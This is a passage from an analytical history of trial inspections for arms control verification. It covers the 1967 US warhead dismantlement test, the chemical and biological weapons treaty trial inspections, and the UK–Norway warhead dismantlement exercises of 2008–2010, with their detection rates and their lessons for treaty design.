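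ACDA tested this in the main exercise and then in more depth at Oak Ridge, using specially prepared samples. It counted each analysis of each sample as one sample operation. Laboratory staff falsified 187 of the 504 sample operations.

| Exercise | Inspectors | Operations falsified | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium at Rocky Flats | Military | 48 | 3 |
| Uranium at Oak Ridge | Military | 32 | 0 |
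| Special uranium exercise | Military | 95 | 4 |
| Special uranium exercise | Professional scientists | 12 | 0 |
| Total | | 187 | 7 |

The detection rate was just under 4 per cent. Giving inspectors more to do didn't help. Some teams carried out the analyses themselves and others only watched technicians do them, but the host controlled the equipment and materials in both cases. In the special exercise, teams that only watched made all four detections.

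Expertise made no obvious difference either. The professional scientists worked for the company that ran the Oak Ridge plant, and each specialised in one of the three kinds of analysis. They spent longer on each sample than the officers did, partly because they were listing ways the host might be cheating, but they caught none of the 12 attempts. Inspectors with a 4 per cent detection rate would miss all 12 about 63 per cent of the time, so there is no reason to think the scientists were worse than the officers. But if they had been able to catch one attempt in four, they would have had only a 3 per cent chance of missing every one.

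ACDA nevertheless described a 4 per cent detection rate as "a substantial risk for the evader". That would be true if the attempts were independent, since a host would have to falsify many measurements to steal a useful amount. It would have a 180 in 187 chance, or about 96.3 per cent, of getting away with each one. The chance of at least one being caught would be about even after 19 falsified measurements and about nine in ten after 61.

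However, the attempts were almost certainly not independent. Three of the seven detections came from one team and one faulty instrument. The inspectors became suspicious because its false reading did not match what they could see in their own test. After the laboratory fixed the fault, the same trick worked every time. Another detection happened because a technician who did not know about the scheme mentioned in front of the inspectors that someone had changed a part the night before. The organisers then briefed the technicians more fully, and no one made that kind of slip again. Two of the remaining three detections involved attempts to swap materials inside the sealed cabinets used for handling plutonium, and in one case the inspectors correctly estimated the impurities that the host had added.

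A host that had rehearsed properly would have found the faulty instrument before the inspectors arrived. ACDA acknowledged that evasion became more effective as the test went on, and that the evasion methods were relatively unsophisticated. At a conference after the test, specialists agreed that a host could probably overstate the uranium-235 by about 5 per cent without skilled inspectors noticing. For the amount in the American offer, that would be 3,000 kilograms.

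Still, ACDA had a point, because the laboratory staff in the test could fix their mistakes and carry on, whereas a real host's first mistake might expose it. However well a government has practised, it can't be sure that a secret scheme involving several instruments and many technicians will work on the first day. The risk of an early mistake is a real deterrent, but it doesn't keep growing with every sample in the way the calculation suggests.

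In the main uranium exercise, ACDA credited a detection only if the team also named the method of cheating, so a justified suspicion with the wrong explanation did not count towards the 4 per cent figure. The summary volume also does not give the number of false accusations for the 317 honest operations, so nobody can tell whether the seven correct calls reflected any skill.

### What the inspectors learned about the weapons

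ACDA's other main concern was how much a Soviet inspector would learn. The host did not try to hide anything, because the aim was to find out what would leak. AEC classification specialists attended every inspection and listed each secret that was in view, whether or not the inspectors noticed it. The inspectors' own notes, sketches and photographs captured only 56 per cent of the secrets on average, though real Soviet weapons experts might have done better.

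| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | A5 (on paper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught | 3% | 40% | 53% | 62% | 100% |
| Secrets exposed, whole inspection | 34 | 41 | 60 | 112 | Not counted |
| Secrets exposed while examining the weapons | 2 | 4 | 6 | 58 | Not counted |
| Experts' score for value to a foreign country | 8.6 | 18.1 | 27.4 | 97.2 | 445.2 |

The totals for the whole inspection count some secrets more than once because inspectors could learn them in two places. Without the repeats, there were 33 secrets at the lowest level and 60 at the highest.

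To get the value scores, ACDA asked anonymous experts how useful the information would be to a country like the Soviet Union and to a country without nuclear weapons, such as Sweden, and averaged the answers. The scores have no natural unit. A few experts gave extremely high marks to a complete weapon design, which pulled up the average for A5.

Each increase in access caught more fakes but also exposed more secrets. Moving from A1 to A2 caught 12 more fakes out of 32, exposed two more secrets during the weapon inspection and added about ten points of value. Moving to A3 caught four more fakes, exposed two more secrets and added nine points. Adding X-rays caught only three more fakes but exposed 52 more secrets and added 70 points. To a negotiator choosing from this table, the open door and the Geiger counter would seem worth the added disclosure, but the X-rays would not.

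There are two reasons to be cautious about the favorable balance at A2 between detecting fakes and revealing secrets. First, it exists partly because ACDA built a quarter of the fakes to be caught at that level. Second, ACDA's experts ranked the new information at A2 as less valuable than that at any other level, but the AEC disagreed. Labowitz wrote in the memo in the FAS archive that access beyond a weapon's basic external features and weight, even with a portable Geiger counter, revealed "extremely sensitive" design information, particularly for some thermonuclear weapons. The AEC had reason to be strict because its job was to guard such secrets, while the experts were giving personal opinions. The disagreement would have been hard to settle without knowing what the Soviet Union already knew.

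At the low access level A1, 21 of the 34 exposed secrets came out during plant tours rather than from looking at weapons. Workers used tools and fixtures shaped to fit particular parts, so an inspector who measured a tool learned about the part. Inspectors also worked out the dimensions of nuclear components from empty containers. The containers were unclassified, and nobody had considered what someone who also saw the bombs could learn from them.

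One team collected a tiny sample of radioactive material in a work area that the plant had cleaned to its normal standard, and analysis of the sample revealed a classified fact. ACDA warned that an inspector could carry out such dust on shoes or clothing without the escorts noticing. A host can hide equipment by covering it or closing a door, but making sure that visitors carry out no dust is much harder.

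### The missing 800 pounds

The inspectors also tried to compare the weight of each batch of weapons with the weight of everything that came out of it. In principle, this is a check on the closed box, because the output would weigh less than the weapons if the host secretly kept some parts.

In practice the accounts were too inaccurate to be useful. The worst error was 800 pounds, which was about 3 per cent of the average weight of a batch but about 93 per cent of the weight of the uranium and plutonium recovered from one. An error of that size could have hidden the removal of nearly all the material that the inspection was supposed to track.

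Inspectors made some of the mistakes themselves, copying numbers wrongly and misconverting kilograms to pounds. Three of the four teams that followed one batch came within 12 pounds of a perfect balance, while the fourth was 800 pounds out. But all eight results for the last two batches were out by about 250 to 480 pounds in the same direction, which looks more like a problem with the scales or the plants' records. Pantex's scales were unreliable, and some bombs were too large for them. An unknown amount of metal also went up the chimney during smelting.

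ACDA advised weighing the uranium and plutonium separately on sensitive laboratory scales. It didn't expect an exact balance for whole weapons even with better equipment.

### What ACDA recommended

ACDA concluded that an adversary's inspectors should not visit the existing plants. It recommended a single new facility with tools that fit many weapons, so that the tools would not reveal the shape of any of them. The host should mask revealing features on the outside of weapons, crush or smelt the scrap before anyone saw it, stir the ashes after burning explosives, blend uranium from different weapons, and clean the facility thoroughly.

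ACDA estimated that these precautions would reduce the number of secrets exposed from 34 to one at the lowest access level, from 41 to three at A2, and from 60 to five at A3. At A4, 59 secrets would still be exposed, because masking the outside of a bomb does not block X-rays. These figures were only calculations, since nobody had tested the new facility.

ACDA's recommendations on access depended on what the United States wanted. If it wanted to protect its secrets, inspectors should see only the outside of the weapons, though ACDA accepted that they would have very little confidence in what they saw. If it wanted to be reasonably certain that the other side was destroying real weapons, inspectors needed complete access. ACDA offered a chart of the trade-off for anyone who would settle for something in between. On ACDA's own estimates, intermediate access deserved more attention than it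 got. Three secrets exposed at A2 is not many if a special facility could keep the 40 per cent detection rate, but masking might have lowered that rate, and the AEC would have objected to the Geiger counters.

ACDA was much firmer in advising that inspectors analyse uranium and plutonium in a laboratory they completely controlled or send the samples home. The 4 per cent detection rate strongly supported this advice.

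ACDA also wanted inspectors to practise thoroughly, with full dress rehearsals if possible, and recommended having spare equipment when schedules were tight. The plants had put normal production ahead of the test, so some teams had to do their laboratory work out of order. ACDA asked for inspections to take priority next time. It also wanted American inspectors to hold another full test before any foreigners came, in the actual facility and with the types of weapon that the treaty covered. ACDA wrote that FT-34 had shown that "all problems cannot be anticipated".

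The AEC's staff had doubted the test's value beforehand and still did afterwards. According to Labowitz's memo in the FAS archive, one reason was that the government had decided it didn't matter whether the Soviet Union destroyed real weapons, provided it transferred the agreed amount of uranium and plutonium. The proposal was part of a wider plan to stop producing such material for weapons, so nobody could replace what was handed over.

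If that was the policy, identifying fakes was indeed a side issue. But measuring the uranium then mattered most, and that was where inspectors had missed 96 per cent of the cheating. None of Labowitz's three main observations about the results mentioned the laboratories. The test also weakened the argument for destroying weapons in public. Goldberg had included public destruction to persuade the Soviet Union that the offer was real disarmament, but an audience that couldn't tell a bomb from a fake would have seen little proof of that.

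### How later authors read the results

ACDA released most of the report after a freedom of information request, and Frank von Hippel of Princeton University summarised it for other arms control researchers (von Hippel (1990), in *The 1969 ACDA study on warhead dismantlement*). He stressed how much a special facility would reduce the leaks. He also noted that the test had no special procedure for checking which type of weapon the host was dismantling, a problem researchers were working on by the time he wrote.

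The Russian edition of von Hippel's summary appears to contain two mistakes. Its table of detection rates has one column for ordinary inspectors and another for weapons experts, but both columns match the results of the experts' paper exercise. The table therefore implies that inspectors in the field caught 20 per cent of fakes at A2 and A3, when they caught 40 and 53 per cent. The edition also gives 445 as the number of secrets that inspectors would learn by dismantling weapons themselves, but that number is the experts' value score for A5, and ACDA never counted the secrets at that level.

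Anderson, Beach and colleagues (2012) assessed the British defence ministry's research on verifying dismantlement in *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement*, written for British Pugwash, a group of scientists concerned with disarmament. They took the test's main finding to be that inspectors need a high level of access to reach high confidence, which conflicts with secrecy, so governments would have to agree on a compromise. This is a fair reading of ACDA's conclusions. They also repeated, without examining it, ACDA's claim about a substantial risk to the evader.

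Anderson and colleagues described two later ways of easing the conflict. One was the information barrier, which British researchers were developing. The other came from a 1997 US Department of Energy study, which suggested that inspectors might have to follow a warhead from its military storage site to the dismantling plant. The inspectors in FT-34, however, first saw each object at Pantex and had to decide what it was from its appearance and whatever readings they could take. If they had watched soldiers remove it from a missile, they would have had another good reason to believe it was real.

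Steven Aftergood, who ran the online archive of the test's records, called the test "a road not taken" in *Once Upon a Time the US Led the World* (Aftergood 2005). He admired the government's willingness to test a policy before adopting it, and noted that ACDA had found both weaknesses in the procedure and ways to reduce them. *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*, a later article from the Federation of American Scientists, was more pessimistic. It said that officials in the 1960s had seen secure and verifiable dismantlement as "a difficult and possibly insurmountable problem", and contrasted this with new measurement techniques that might identify a warhead without revealing its design.

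The earlier account is closer to what ACDA found. Its staff thought that they could protect nearly all the secrets by using a suitable building, and that inspectors with complete access could be reasonably certain the weapons were real. But they couldn't protect the secrets and give inspectors that certainty at the same time.

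## Trial inspections of chemical and biological plants

Two decades after the bomb test in Texas, states negotiating a ban on chemical weapons began to rehearse inspections at their own factories and military bases. By August 1990 at least 15 of them had reported on a trial. They published the reports while still drafting the treaty, so readers can compare the trials with the rules that negotiators adopted. The trials were much gentler than the Texas test. Of the seven in the table below, only one, in France, had a planted violation for the inspectors to find.

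### Why negotiators wanted trials

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical weapons in war but let states keep making and storing them. Negotiators at the Conference on Disarmament, a body of 40 states in Geneva, wanted a complete ban. According to *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer 1990), a guide published by UNIDIR, the talks sped up in 1984, when negotiators agreed on the structure of a joint draft. They called it the "rolling text" and kept revising it.

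The civil chemical industry was particularly difficult because some of its products could also be used to make weapons. Dimethyl methylphosphonate, for example, is both a commercial flame retardant and an ingredient of the nerve agent sarin. The drafters sorted chemicals into three schedules: Schedule 1 for weapon agents and their closest ingredients, Schedule 2 for chemicals useful for weapons that also had civil uses, and Schedule 3 for those that industry used in large amounts. Inspectors would routinely visit plants that handled Schedule 2 chemicals to check that they made what they had declared and nothing from Schedule 1.

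Without trial inspections of existing plants, the Canadian government found it very hard to estimate what staff and equipment an inspectorate would need (Canada's *Systems study international verification organisation* (1987)). The study left out challenge inspection, partly on the assumption that inspectors would need immediate and full access, which left only one possible method. Trials at military bases soon cast doubt on that assumption.

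In the summer of 1988, the Conference's committee on chemical weapons proposed that interested countries hold national trial inspections. A Swedish working paper that September supplied a common format for the reports. Each state would first set out the aim of the trial, the part of the draft treaty it was testing, and what the plant had declared. It would then report under about 25 headings, from the inspectors' mandate and equipment to the handling of samples and the effect on production. One heading covered the plant's actual, as opposed to declared, activity and another covered anomalies, so a state that planted a violation could record it. But the format didn't require states to report how many violations the organisers had planted or how often inspectors had wrongly accused the plant.

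In June 1989, the chairman of the consultations on the trials summed up the first round in the Conference on Disarmament's *National trial inspections* (1989). Many more trials followed. The document list of the Conference on Disarmament (1990) includes 17 trial reports from 12 states on both sides of the Cold War, including the Soviet Union, India and Egypt. Ten of the reports dealt with challenge inspections, which suggests that attention had shifted from routine checks on industry to the harder problem of inspecting suspected sites. Switzerland was not a member of the Conference but contributed its own 30-page report, *National trial inspection* (1990).

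### How a routine trial worked

West Germany's trial of February 1989, one of several reported in a volume of Conference on Disarmament papers (1989), followed the draft treaty closely. Government experts acted as the international inspectors and visited a plant inside a large chemical complex. The plant made a Schedule 2 chemical, used in medicines and resins, for only a few weeks a year, and made about 30 other products in the same equipment the rest of the time. It could have made ten times as much of the chemical as it did, and the staff could switch to another product within a week. The inspectors therefore had to check both the declared batches and what the plant might be doing between them.

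The company first sent in a declaration and answered a questionnaire. On 24 January the inspectors made an initial visit, toured the plant and agreed with the managers on its boundaries, the sampling points and how to handle secrets. They could read the production figures only on the premises, where the papers would then stay locked up. They were not allowed to see temperatures, pressures or reaction times.

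Five inspectors came back on 9 February and finished in one day. At the opening briefing, the managers explained the safety rules and said what was running. The inspectors then toured the plant, chose where to take samples and picked one storage tank to measure.

Most of the evidence came from the records. The inspectors drew up a mass balance, which compares what went into a process with what came out. Suppose a reaction needs two tonnes of raw material per tonne of product. If a company bought 200 tonnes and has none left, but can account for only 80 tonnes of product, then 40 tonnes of raw material are missing and the inspectors can ask where they went. The West Germans took the conversion factors from published chemistry, so the company did not have to reveal how efficient its process was. The company also covered the names of suppliers and customers on the invoices, leaving visible only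 the countries to which it had sold the product.

Laboratory staff tested the individual samples for the declared chemical while the inspectors watched. They then tested a mixture of all the samples for phosphorus, arsenic, sulphur, chlorine and aromatic compounds. The managers had said that none of these should be present, so any trace would have been suspicious. Nerve agents contain phosphorus, and mustard gas contains sulphur and chlorine. Testing for elements also reveals little about how a company makes its product. However, the method works only where the plant's legitimate products lack those elements. At a plant that makes phosphorus-based flame retardants, the test would detect phosphorus even if the plant made no weapons.

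The samples and the quantities matched the declaration, and the inspectors recorded this on a short form. West Germany judged the trial successful.

### One planted violation

The table compares seven early trials. The lengths exclude initial visits, and "none mentioned" means that the state's report describes no deliberate cheating.

| Trial | Site | Inspectors | Length | Planted violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
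| Britain, October 1988 | Large ammunition depot | 4 | 2 days | None mentioned |
| West Germany, February 1989 | Multi-purpose chemical plant | 5 | 1 day | None mentioned |
| United States, February 1989 | Flame retardant plant, West Virginia | 6 | 2½ days | None mentioned |
| France, March 1989 | Multi-purpose chemical plant | 3 | 2 days | Yes, one |
| Britain, March 1989 | Smaller ammunition depot | 5 | 2 days | None mentioned |
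| Belgium, reported April 1989 | Undeclared chemical plant | 2 | 1 day | None mentioned |
| Egypt, reported January 1990 | Multi-purpose chemical plant | 5 | 1½ days | None mentioned |

At the French plant, the managers diverted a small amount of an intermediate, a chemical made partway through the process. The inspectors, three chemistry specialists, had 14 months of the plant's accounts and standard figures for how much material each stage should consume. They also asked for monthly production returns going back several years. They noticed the diversion, and the plant's representative explained it as an undeclared sale to meet market demand.

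A single successful trial is very little evidence of the detection rate, because inspectors who caught only a third of such diversions would still have had a one-in-three chance of succeeding. The French organisers may also have unintentionally steered the inspectors towards the right records. A control team of four wrote the scenario with the plant's managers, so they knew what was missing when they helped the inspectors request information and process the results.

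France told the Conference on Disarmament that the diversion in its test had been relatively easy to detect, and that inspectors might miss a systematic diversion backed by a second set of accounts. The test did not cover secret production in another building on the same site, which France called a very delicate question.

West Germany was more confident about records. It thought significant falsification could be "virtually ruled out" in its case because a large company's documents depend on one another in so many ways, though it did not extend this claim to small firms. The argument has some merit, since a clerk who wants to hide a delivery may have to change a weight card, an invoice, a stock list and a production diary, and make them all agree. But a government that had ordered the cheating could prepare the whole set in advance. Nobody in the West German trial tried to falsify anything,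 so it did not resolve the French doubt.

The American inspectors also checked how reactors had been used. At a plant run by Akzo Chemicals in West Virginia, they spent about three hours on a mass balance for 1988. They then went through the daily records of the main reactor system to estimate production by a second method, and searched the records of two others to see what those had been used for. This let them account for the working and idle time of all three. The check is useful in a plant that could make many things, because a secret batch takes reactor time as well as raw material, but it still relied on the company's own records.

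### What went wrong at honest plants

Even where nobody cheated, the trials turned up ways in which somebody could have done.

Belgium held a trial visit to a plant that had nothing to declare, a type of visit the draft treaty did not yet provide for. Two scientists, with a diplomat observing, had one day to decide whether the plant was making any listed chemical. They wanted to search the company's computer for undeclared chemicals in the warehouse, but the system listed chemicals by the company's own code numbers, and a search for a nonsense code would show that the chemical was not present. Checking the entire warehouse by hand instead was practically impossible in the time.

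Belgium had similar worries about the laboratory, which was 20 kilometres from the plant. An inspector was not always present during the analysis, and Belgium warned that a technician could disconnect a computerised instrument from the real sample and display a different result. It wanted at least one inspector on each team to be a trained analytical chemist, but the failure of the professional scientists at Oak Ridge in 1967 suggests that this might not be enough.

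In France, the plant's laboratory was too busy with its own work to analyze the inspectors' samples. The inspectors settled for air samples, and the results came back after the inspection was over. France recommended that in future a plant's laboratory should be able to deliver results within 24 hours.

Egypt's mass balance shows how ordinary production losses can hide the diversion of a chemical. Inspectors found half a tonne less toluene, a common solvent, than they had calculated. They attributed the shortfall to an incomplete reaction (8.9 per cent) and handling losses (1.1 per cent). If both percentages refer to the toluene that went in, the plant had used about five tonnes. The explanation is plausible, but if the reaction was more efficient than the plant's staff said, some of the missing toluene could have been diverted without changing the totals. To rule this out, inspectors would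 have to measure the yield themselves or learn more about the process, and Egypt complained that checking a declaration required intrusive access to process data.

Egypt also asked, but did not answer, how inspectors could know what a multi-purpose plant had done between visits, other than by checking the mass balance at the next one.

### Challenge inspections at military sites

Challenge inspections could take inspectors to suspected sites outside the declared plants. Cooper (1990), a technical adviser to the British delegation in Geneva, wrote in *Inspections on Request* that they were originally to be "rather dramatic measures of last resort". An accused state would have every reason to plead military secrecy. In 1986 Britain proposed that such a state could, in exceptional cases, offer other ways to prove its innocence, and in 1988 Britain began to test how this might work.

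The first British practice inspection took place at a conventional ammunition depot that covered about 20 square kilometres, with more than 200 storage buildings and a 20-kilometre perimeter. Four inspectors had two days, and could go anywhere and have any case of ammunition opened. They began by accepting the commanding officer's offer of an hour-long minibus tour. A host who was cheating could have used that hour to move things. At the second depot, in March 1989, the inspectors put seals on all the gates before they accepted a tour.

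The second depot contained nothing very secret, so the organisers invented some "sensitive" areas that inspectors could enter only in part or not at all. The host covered its information displays and gave the inspectors only a schematic plan of the site. The inspectors chose buildings and ammunition at random, took soil samples and checked the drains against a chart. They felt they had obtained what they needed.

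Britain drew several lessons from the two exercises. Five inspectors might be too few to seal and search a very large site. An expert in the activity the host claimed to be conducting would help the team judge whether the claim was plausible. A host could remove a good deal of ammunition within 48 hours, so an advance party might have to seal the site at once. It was surprisingly difficult to prove that a shell was not a chemical weapon. Markings could be false. X-rays could show a liquid inside, but would miss some powders and might reveal secret design details, as in the American bomb test. Firing the shell required a suitable range, and cutting it open was dangerous.

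On several occasions, the British inspectors were satisfied with partial access. Britain took this as a sign that a real challenge inspection need not involve free access to every part of a site. That may well be right when the host is honest. But the inspectors' satisfaction depended partly on how cooperative the host seemed, and a cheat can seem cooperative too. There was also apparently no hidden chemical shell to find, so the trials did not test whether inspectors with partial access would miss one.

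A British minister told Parliament that, as far as the government knew, Britain was the first country to carry out practice inspections of this kind (Hansard (1989)). By November 1990 the government had completed six in two years. They were meant to test whether Britain could demonstrate compliance while protecting its security interests, and to draw lessons for the negotiations (Hansard (1990)). The stated aims did not include measuring how often inspectors would catch a violator. Britain had published a 25-page analysis, *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990), that July.

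The main British idea was random selective access, in which inspectors enter only a random sample of the buildings. From four trials at military sites, Britain concluded that inspectors could work effectively without learning a state's secrets, even where it stored nuclear weapons. This account comes from Greco's (1991) survey of the draft treaty in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*.

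How well random selection works depends heavily on how many buildings inspectors enter. Suppose a depot has 200 buildings and a cheat has hidden chemical shells in five of them. Inspectors who enter ten buildings at random have a 23 per cent chance of choosing at least one of the five. If they enter 40, the chance rises to 68 per cent. The detection rate would be lower than these figures, because inspectors must also pick out the chemical shells from thousands of ordinary ones.

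West Germany reported on two trial challenge inspections in 1990. Greco cites the first report, the Federal Republic of Germany's *Report on a trial challenge inspection* (1990), along with two others, for the finding that modern instruments could let inspectors check ammunition depots without exposing sensitive information. That would ease the British problem with shells. Greco mentions no planted chemical munitions and gives no error rates, so it remains unclear how reliable the instruments were.

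East Germany proposed to inspect in stages, starting with the least intrusive methods and going further only if the results called for it. The United States later tested this approach in two trials. It spares an honest host much of the intrusion, but the inspection can catch only the cheating that raises suspicion in the first stage. If the first stage raises suspicion in only 30 per cent of cases of cheating, the whole inspection can catch at most 30 per cent, even if the later stages are perfect.

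### What changed in the treaty

Managed access provides the strongest evidence that the trials influenced the treaty. In its 1989 report on the two depots, Britain listed simple precautions for a host: lock away papers, take down charts, log off computers and secure sensitive equipment. It also suggested that a host could shroud secret items and, if necessary, remove part of the shroud. Managed access was in the draft convention by 1991, and the final version allows nearly all of these measures. It also allows buildings to be selected at random, a method Britain had developed in its trials.

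Some of these methods were not new. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles already let a host show that a covered object was harmless by removing part of its cover, or by having it measured or weighed. Britain's trials mainly showed that such methods could work at a chemical challenge inspection.

The idea of a separate annex on confidentiality came from a French working paper dated 16 March 1989, the same month as France's trial. In that trial, the French inspectors took notes only in numbered notebooks, which the plant collected every evening, and left all documents behind. France evidently developed the proposal and the trial together, rather than deriving one from the other. The arrangement for keeping papers locked up at the plant is older, and West Germany took it from the draft of September 1988. By 1991 the draft also had a proposed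 classification with four levels, from information that anyone could see to information that could never leave the site. The trials probably helped with this classification by showing that inspectors could complete a mass balance without seeing prices, customers' names or reaction conditions.

France recommended that plant staff take samples at the inspectors' request and in their presence, and that the plant keep a duplicate. Belgium suggested dividing each sample into three sealed parts, so that a second laboratory could settle a dispute. Similarly, under the final convention, the host's staff normally take the samples while inspectors watch, the host may keep a portion, and analysis takes place on site where possible. A chemist might have proposed these sensible precautions without any trial, so the resemblance is weaker evidence that the trials influenced the convention than the British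 list is.

France also recommended 48 hours' notice for a routine inspection and thought two days on site would be reasonable. The convention requires at least 48 hours' notice for Schedule 2 plants and allows inspectors up to 96 hours there.

Negotiators accepted only part of what the British learned about timing. The convention's rule on recording departing vehicles partly provides the early sealing that Britain wanted. But the host can still have about five days to prepare, and Britain had found that two days were enough to ship out considerable quantities of ammunition.

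The trials also did not settle whether a state could refuse a challenge. Greco wrote in late 1991 that American officials were increasingly leaning toward a limited right of refusal, because of the risk to military secrets. Britain itself joined Australia, Japan and the United States in proposing that inspectors should need the host's approval to set the boundary of a site. This proposal suggests that the practice inspections had not fully convinced these governments that their secrets were safe.

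The trials may have shaped many of the treaty's procedures, but they couldn't have created the political will to accept them. Larger forces had more to do with whether there would be a treaty at all. In the thesis *Establishing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*, Moss (2001) argued that the critical influence was political change in the Soviet Union rather than the widespread wish for a compromise.

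### Were the trials worth it?

Supporters could point out that the trials brought government and industry together. France wrote that its exercise had shown chemical manufacturers and officials from several ministries what the treaty would involve. In the United States, an association whose members had more than 90 per cent of the country's basic chemical manufacturing capacity sent an observer to the West Virginia plant. Company managers who had imagined inspectors shutting down production could see that this did not happen. Egypt and France reported no serious disruption, though the French supervisors' work on the trial equalled three months of a plant manager's time.

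It is less certain that the trials won industry over. Western chemical associations had already become more cooperative, which Greco linked to the new momentum the talks gained from the use of chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq war and from better relations between Washington and Moscow. One can perhaps say only that the trials gave industry a chance to influence the details.

An obvious objection is that the states were assessing themselves. They chose the plants and usually the dates, appointed the inspectors and wrote the reports. Egypt's team included the production manager of the unit under inspection. Two of the six American inspectors worked for the company that owned the plant, and the plant had rearranged its schedule so that the right chemical would be in production. France admitted that the atmosphere in such exercises "by no means corresponds to that of a real inspection".

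The best reply is that most of these states wanted to find out whether the draft rules could work, not to grade inspectors, and a friendly plant is good enough for that. For example, a code number that defeats a computer search will do so whether or not the host is honest. The United States said it saw its first trial as the start of developing procedures, not as a test of nearly final ones. States also published many awkward findings, which they probably would not have done if they had only wanted to look good.

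Trials could also be biased against inspection, because a government that disliked intrusive visits could use one to show how burdensome they were. Egypt ended its report with pointed questions about who would pay for inspections and who would be liable if an inspector leaked a company's secrets. These questions were fair, but also useful to a state that wanted tighter limits on inspections.

The reply does not support claims about detection. West Germany called routine inspection a suitable way to find out whether a plant was obeying the treaty, but it had shown only that inspectors could confirm a true declaration. France learned something about false declarations by staging just one small diversion. Other states could have done the same with little effort by asking a plant manager to alter a few figures without telling the inspection team.

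### Biological and pharmaceutical sites in the 1990s

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system. In the 1990s, while United Nations inspectors were searching chemical and biological sites in Iraq, the convention's members considered adding one. Government experts studied possible methods in 1992 and 1993, and formal negotiations followed. Several governments again held trials. For example, Canada and the Netherlands inspected a large vaccine plant together in 1993, and Britain and Brazil held a joint practice visit in 1996.

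Hidden production is much harder to find at biological plants. A chemical plant needs tonnes of raw material to make tonnes of product, so the mass balance was very useful in the earlier trials, but bacteria multiply. A single cell that divides every half hour can have a billion descendants after 15 hours, so inspectors can tell almost nothing about how much a company grew from the amount it started with. The same fermenter can produce a vaccine one week and a weapon agent the next, and the staff routinely sterilise it in between.

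Sampling is also riskier for a company at a biological plant than at a chemical plant, where a sample may reveal what the plant makes. A few drops of a living culture may contain the production strain itself, which a competitor could grow.

The governments that held trial visits generally reported that inspectors could learn what a plant was doing without taking its commercial secrets. Supporters of regular visits cited these reports as evidence that the advantages far outweighed the disadvantages. American drug companies still worried about their secrets, and in July 2001 the United States rejected the draft agreement, arguing that its measures would put commercial and security information at risk and would not catch determined cheats.

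Trial visits to compliant plants could answer the first objection, at least for companies willing to take part. Testing the second would have required someone to stage a hidden production run for the inspectors to find.

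## The UK–Norway warhead dismantlement exercises

Between 2008 and 2010, Britain and Norway held three exercises in which one country's team inspected an imaginary nuclear weapons site run by the other's. No state with nuclear weapons had previously worked with a state without them on how to verify the dismantling of a warhead. The exercises were role-plays between governments, with no team trying to evade detection, so they produced no detection rate. They did expose many weak points in the inspection and show how strongly a host's manner can affect inspectors' confidence.

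### Why the two countries worked together

Britain had been working on the subject since 1998, when its government promised to develop ways of verifying cuts in nuclear weapons. In 2005, at a conference of Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) members, it offered to work with other governments. Norway accepted, and early in 2007 scientists from four Norwegian laboratories met staff from the British defence ministry and the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), the laboratory that makes British warheads. According to the partners' joint paper, *The United Kingdom – Norway Initiative* (2010), the Norwegians wanted to know how a country like theirs could increase confidence in a nuclear state's disarmament. The participants thought other countries would be much more likely to trust an inspection system if states without nuclear weapons had a part in it.

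Britain also had political reasons. Tom Plant of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, described them in a paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (Plant (2019), in *The Disarmament Laboratory*). The Labour government wanted to keep Britain's nuclear weapons, but in March 2007 more than a quarter of its own MPs voted against its plans to do so. Verification research let ministers show the sceptics some progress on disarmament. Plant thought this was a significant motive but not the only one.

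The third participant was VERTIC, a London organisation that studies how to verify treaties. Its staff helped to set up the project, advised the planners and observed the exercises. VERTIC's account, *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, was published in September 2010. VERTIC was not entirely detached, given its role in the project and its funding from both governments, although an American foundation paid for the report itself. The report is still franker than the governments' own about what went wrong.

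### How to inspect a bomb without learning about it

Article I of the NPT forbids nuclear states from helping non-nuclear states make nuclear weapons, and Article II forbids non-nuclear states from receiving such help. Britain therefore could not tell Norway how a warhead works, and Norway could not accept the information. In the American test of 1967, closer access had exposed more secrets. If inspectors from a non-nuclear state saw such secrets, both countries could be in breach of the treaty.

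The planners got round this by inventing two countries, the nuclear-armed Kingdom of Torland and the Republic of Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons. Torland had promised to dismantle its last ten Odin bombs and invited Luvania to verify the dismantling of one. The planners gave both countries a history, an economy and security worries, and wrote fictional open-source reports for the players. The treaty between the two countries, the Portland Pact, had no text, so the players worked from a separate document on inspection procedures.

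Norway and the UK also swapped roles for the first two exercises. Norwegians played Torland at a Norwegian nuclear site made to look like a weapons laboratory, and the British played the Luvanian inspectors. The mock bomb contained cobalt-60, a radioactive metal widely used in industry and medicine, instead of plutonium.

These precautions made an accidental leak very unlikely, since the only people who might know real warhead secrets were visiting a site that contained none. The swap also let each side see the problem from the other's position.

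The Norwegian hosts did not know what a nuclear state would most want to hide, so they protected whatever seemed worth protecting. In 1967, specialists had followed the inspectors and listed every real secret in view. Nobody could make such a list in Norway, so Torland's later statement that it had protected its secrets is much weaker evidence than a count of exposed secrets would have been.

### December 2008: negotiating access

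The first exercise was a familiarization visit, in which the inspectors toured the site and agreed with the host on what they could do when they returned. A dry run in November showed that a lot of work remained, and the planners later called the dry run indispensable in their slides for the NPT members (Reistad, Burjan and colleagues (2009), in *Presentation on the UK–Norway Initiative on Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Verification*).

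The Luvanian team arrived planning to trace the bomb's route through the site, find the points where chain of custody was weak, and propose seals or measurements to strengthen them. It tried to put the burden on Torland by insisting that it would accept only a plan that could withstand international scrutiny. The Torian hosts were more cautious. They drew out the inspectors' position, referred questions to higher authority and agreed to requests only "in principle", which left them free to refuse later. This was partly a bargaining tactic, but it also had a good security reason: facts that are harmless individually can reveal a secret when combined, so a host may need to see all the requests before it grants any.

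The inspectors wanted to use the information barrier on the bomb before it went into a container, because a reading from a closed container would show only that something inside gave the right signal. Torland refused because it suspected that the inspectors wanted a longer look at the bomb. The British players, who acted as the inspectors, admitted that this was part of their motive. Their technical reason was also reasonable, and a real host would often find it hard to tell how much each motive mattered.

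The Norwegians also disagreed among themselves. They generally granted access unless they could find a security or non-proliferation reason to refuse it, but their head of security objected bitterly and wanted the inspectors to justify each request instead.

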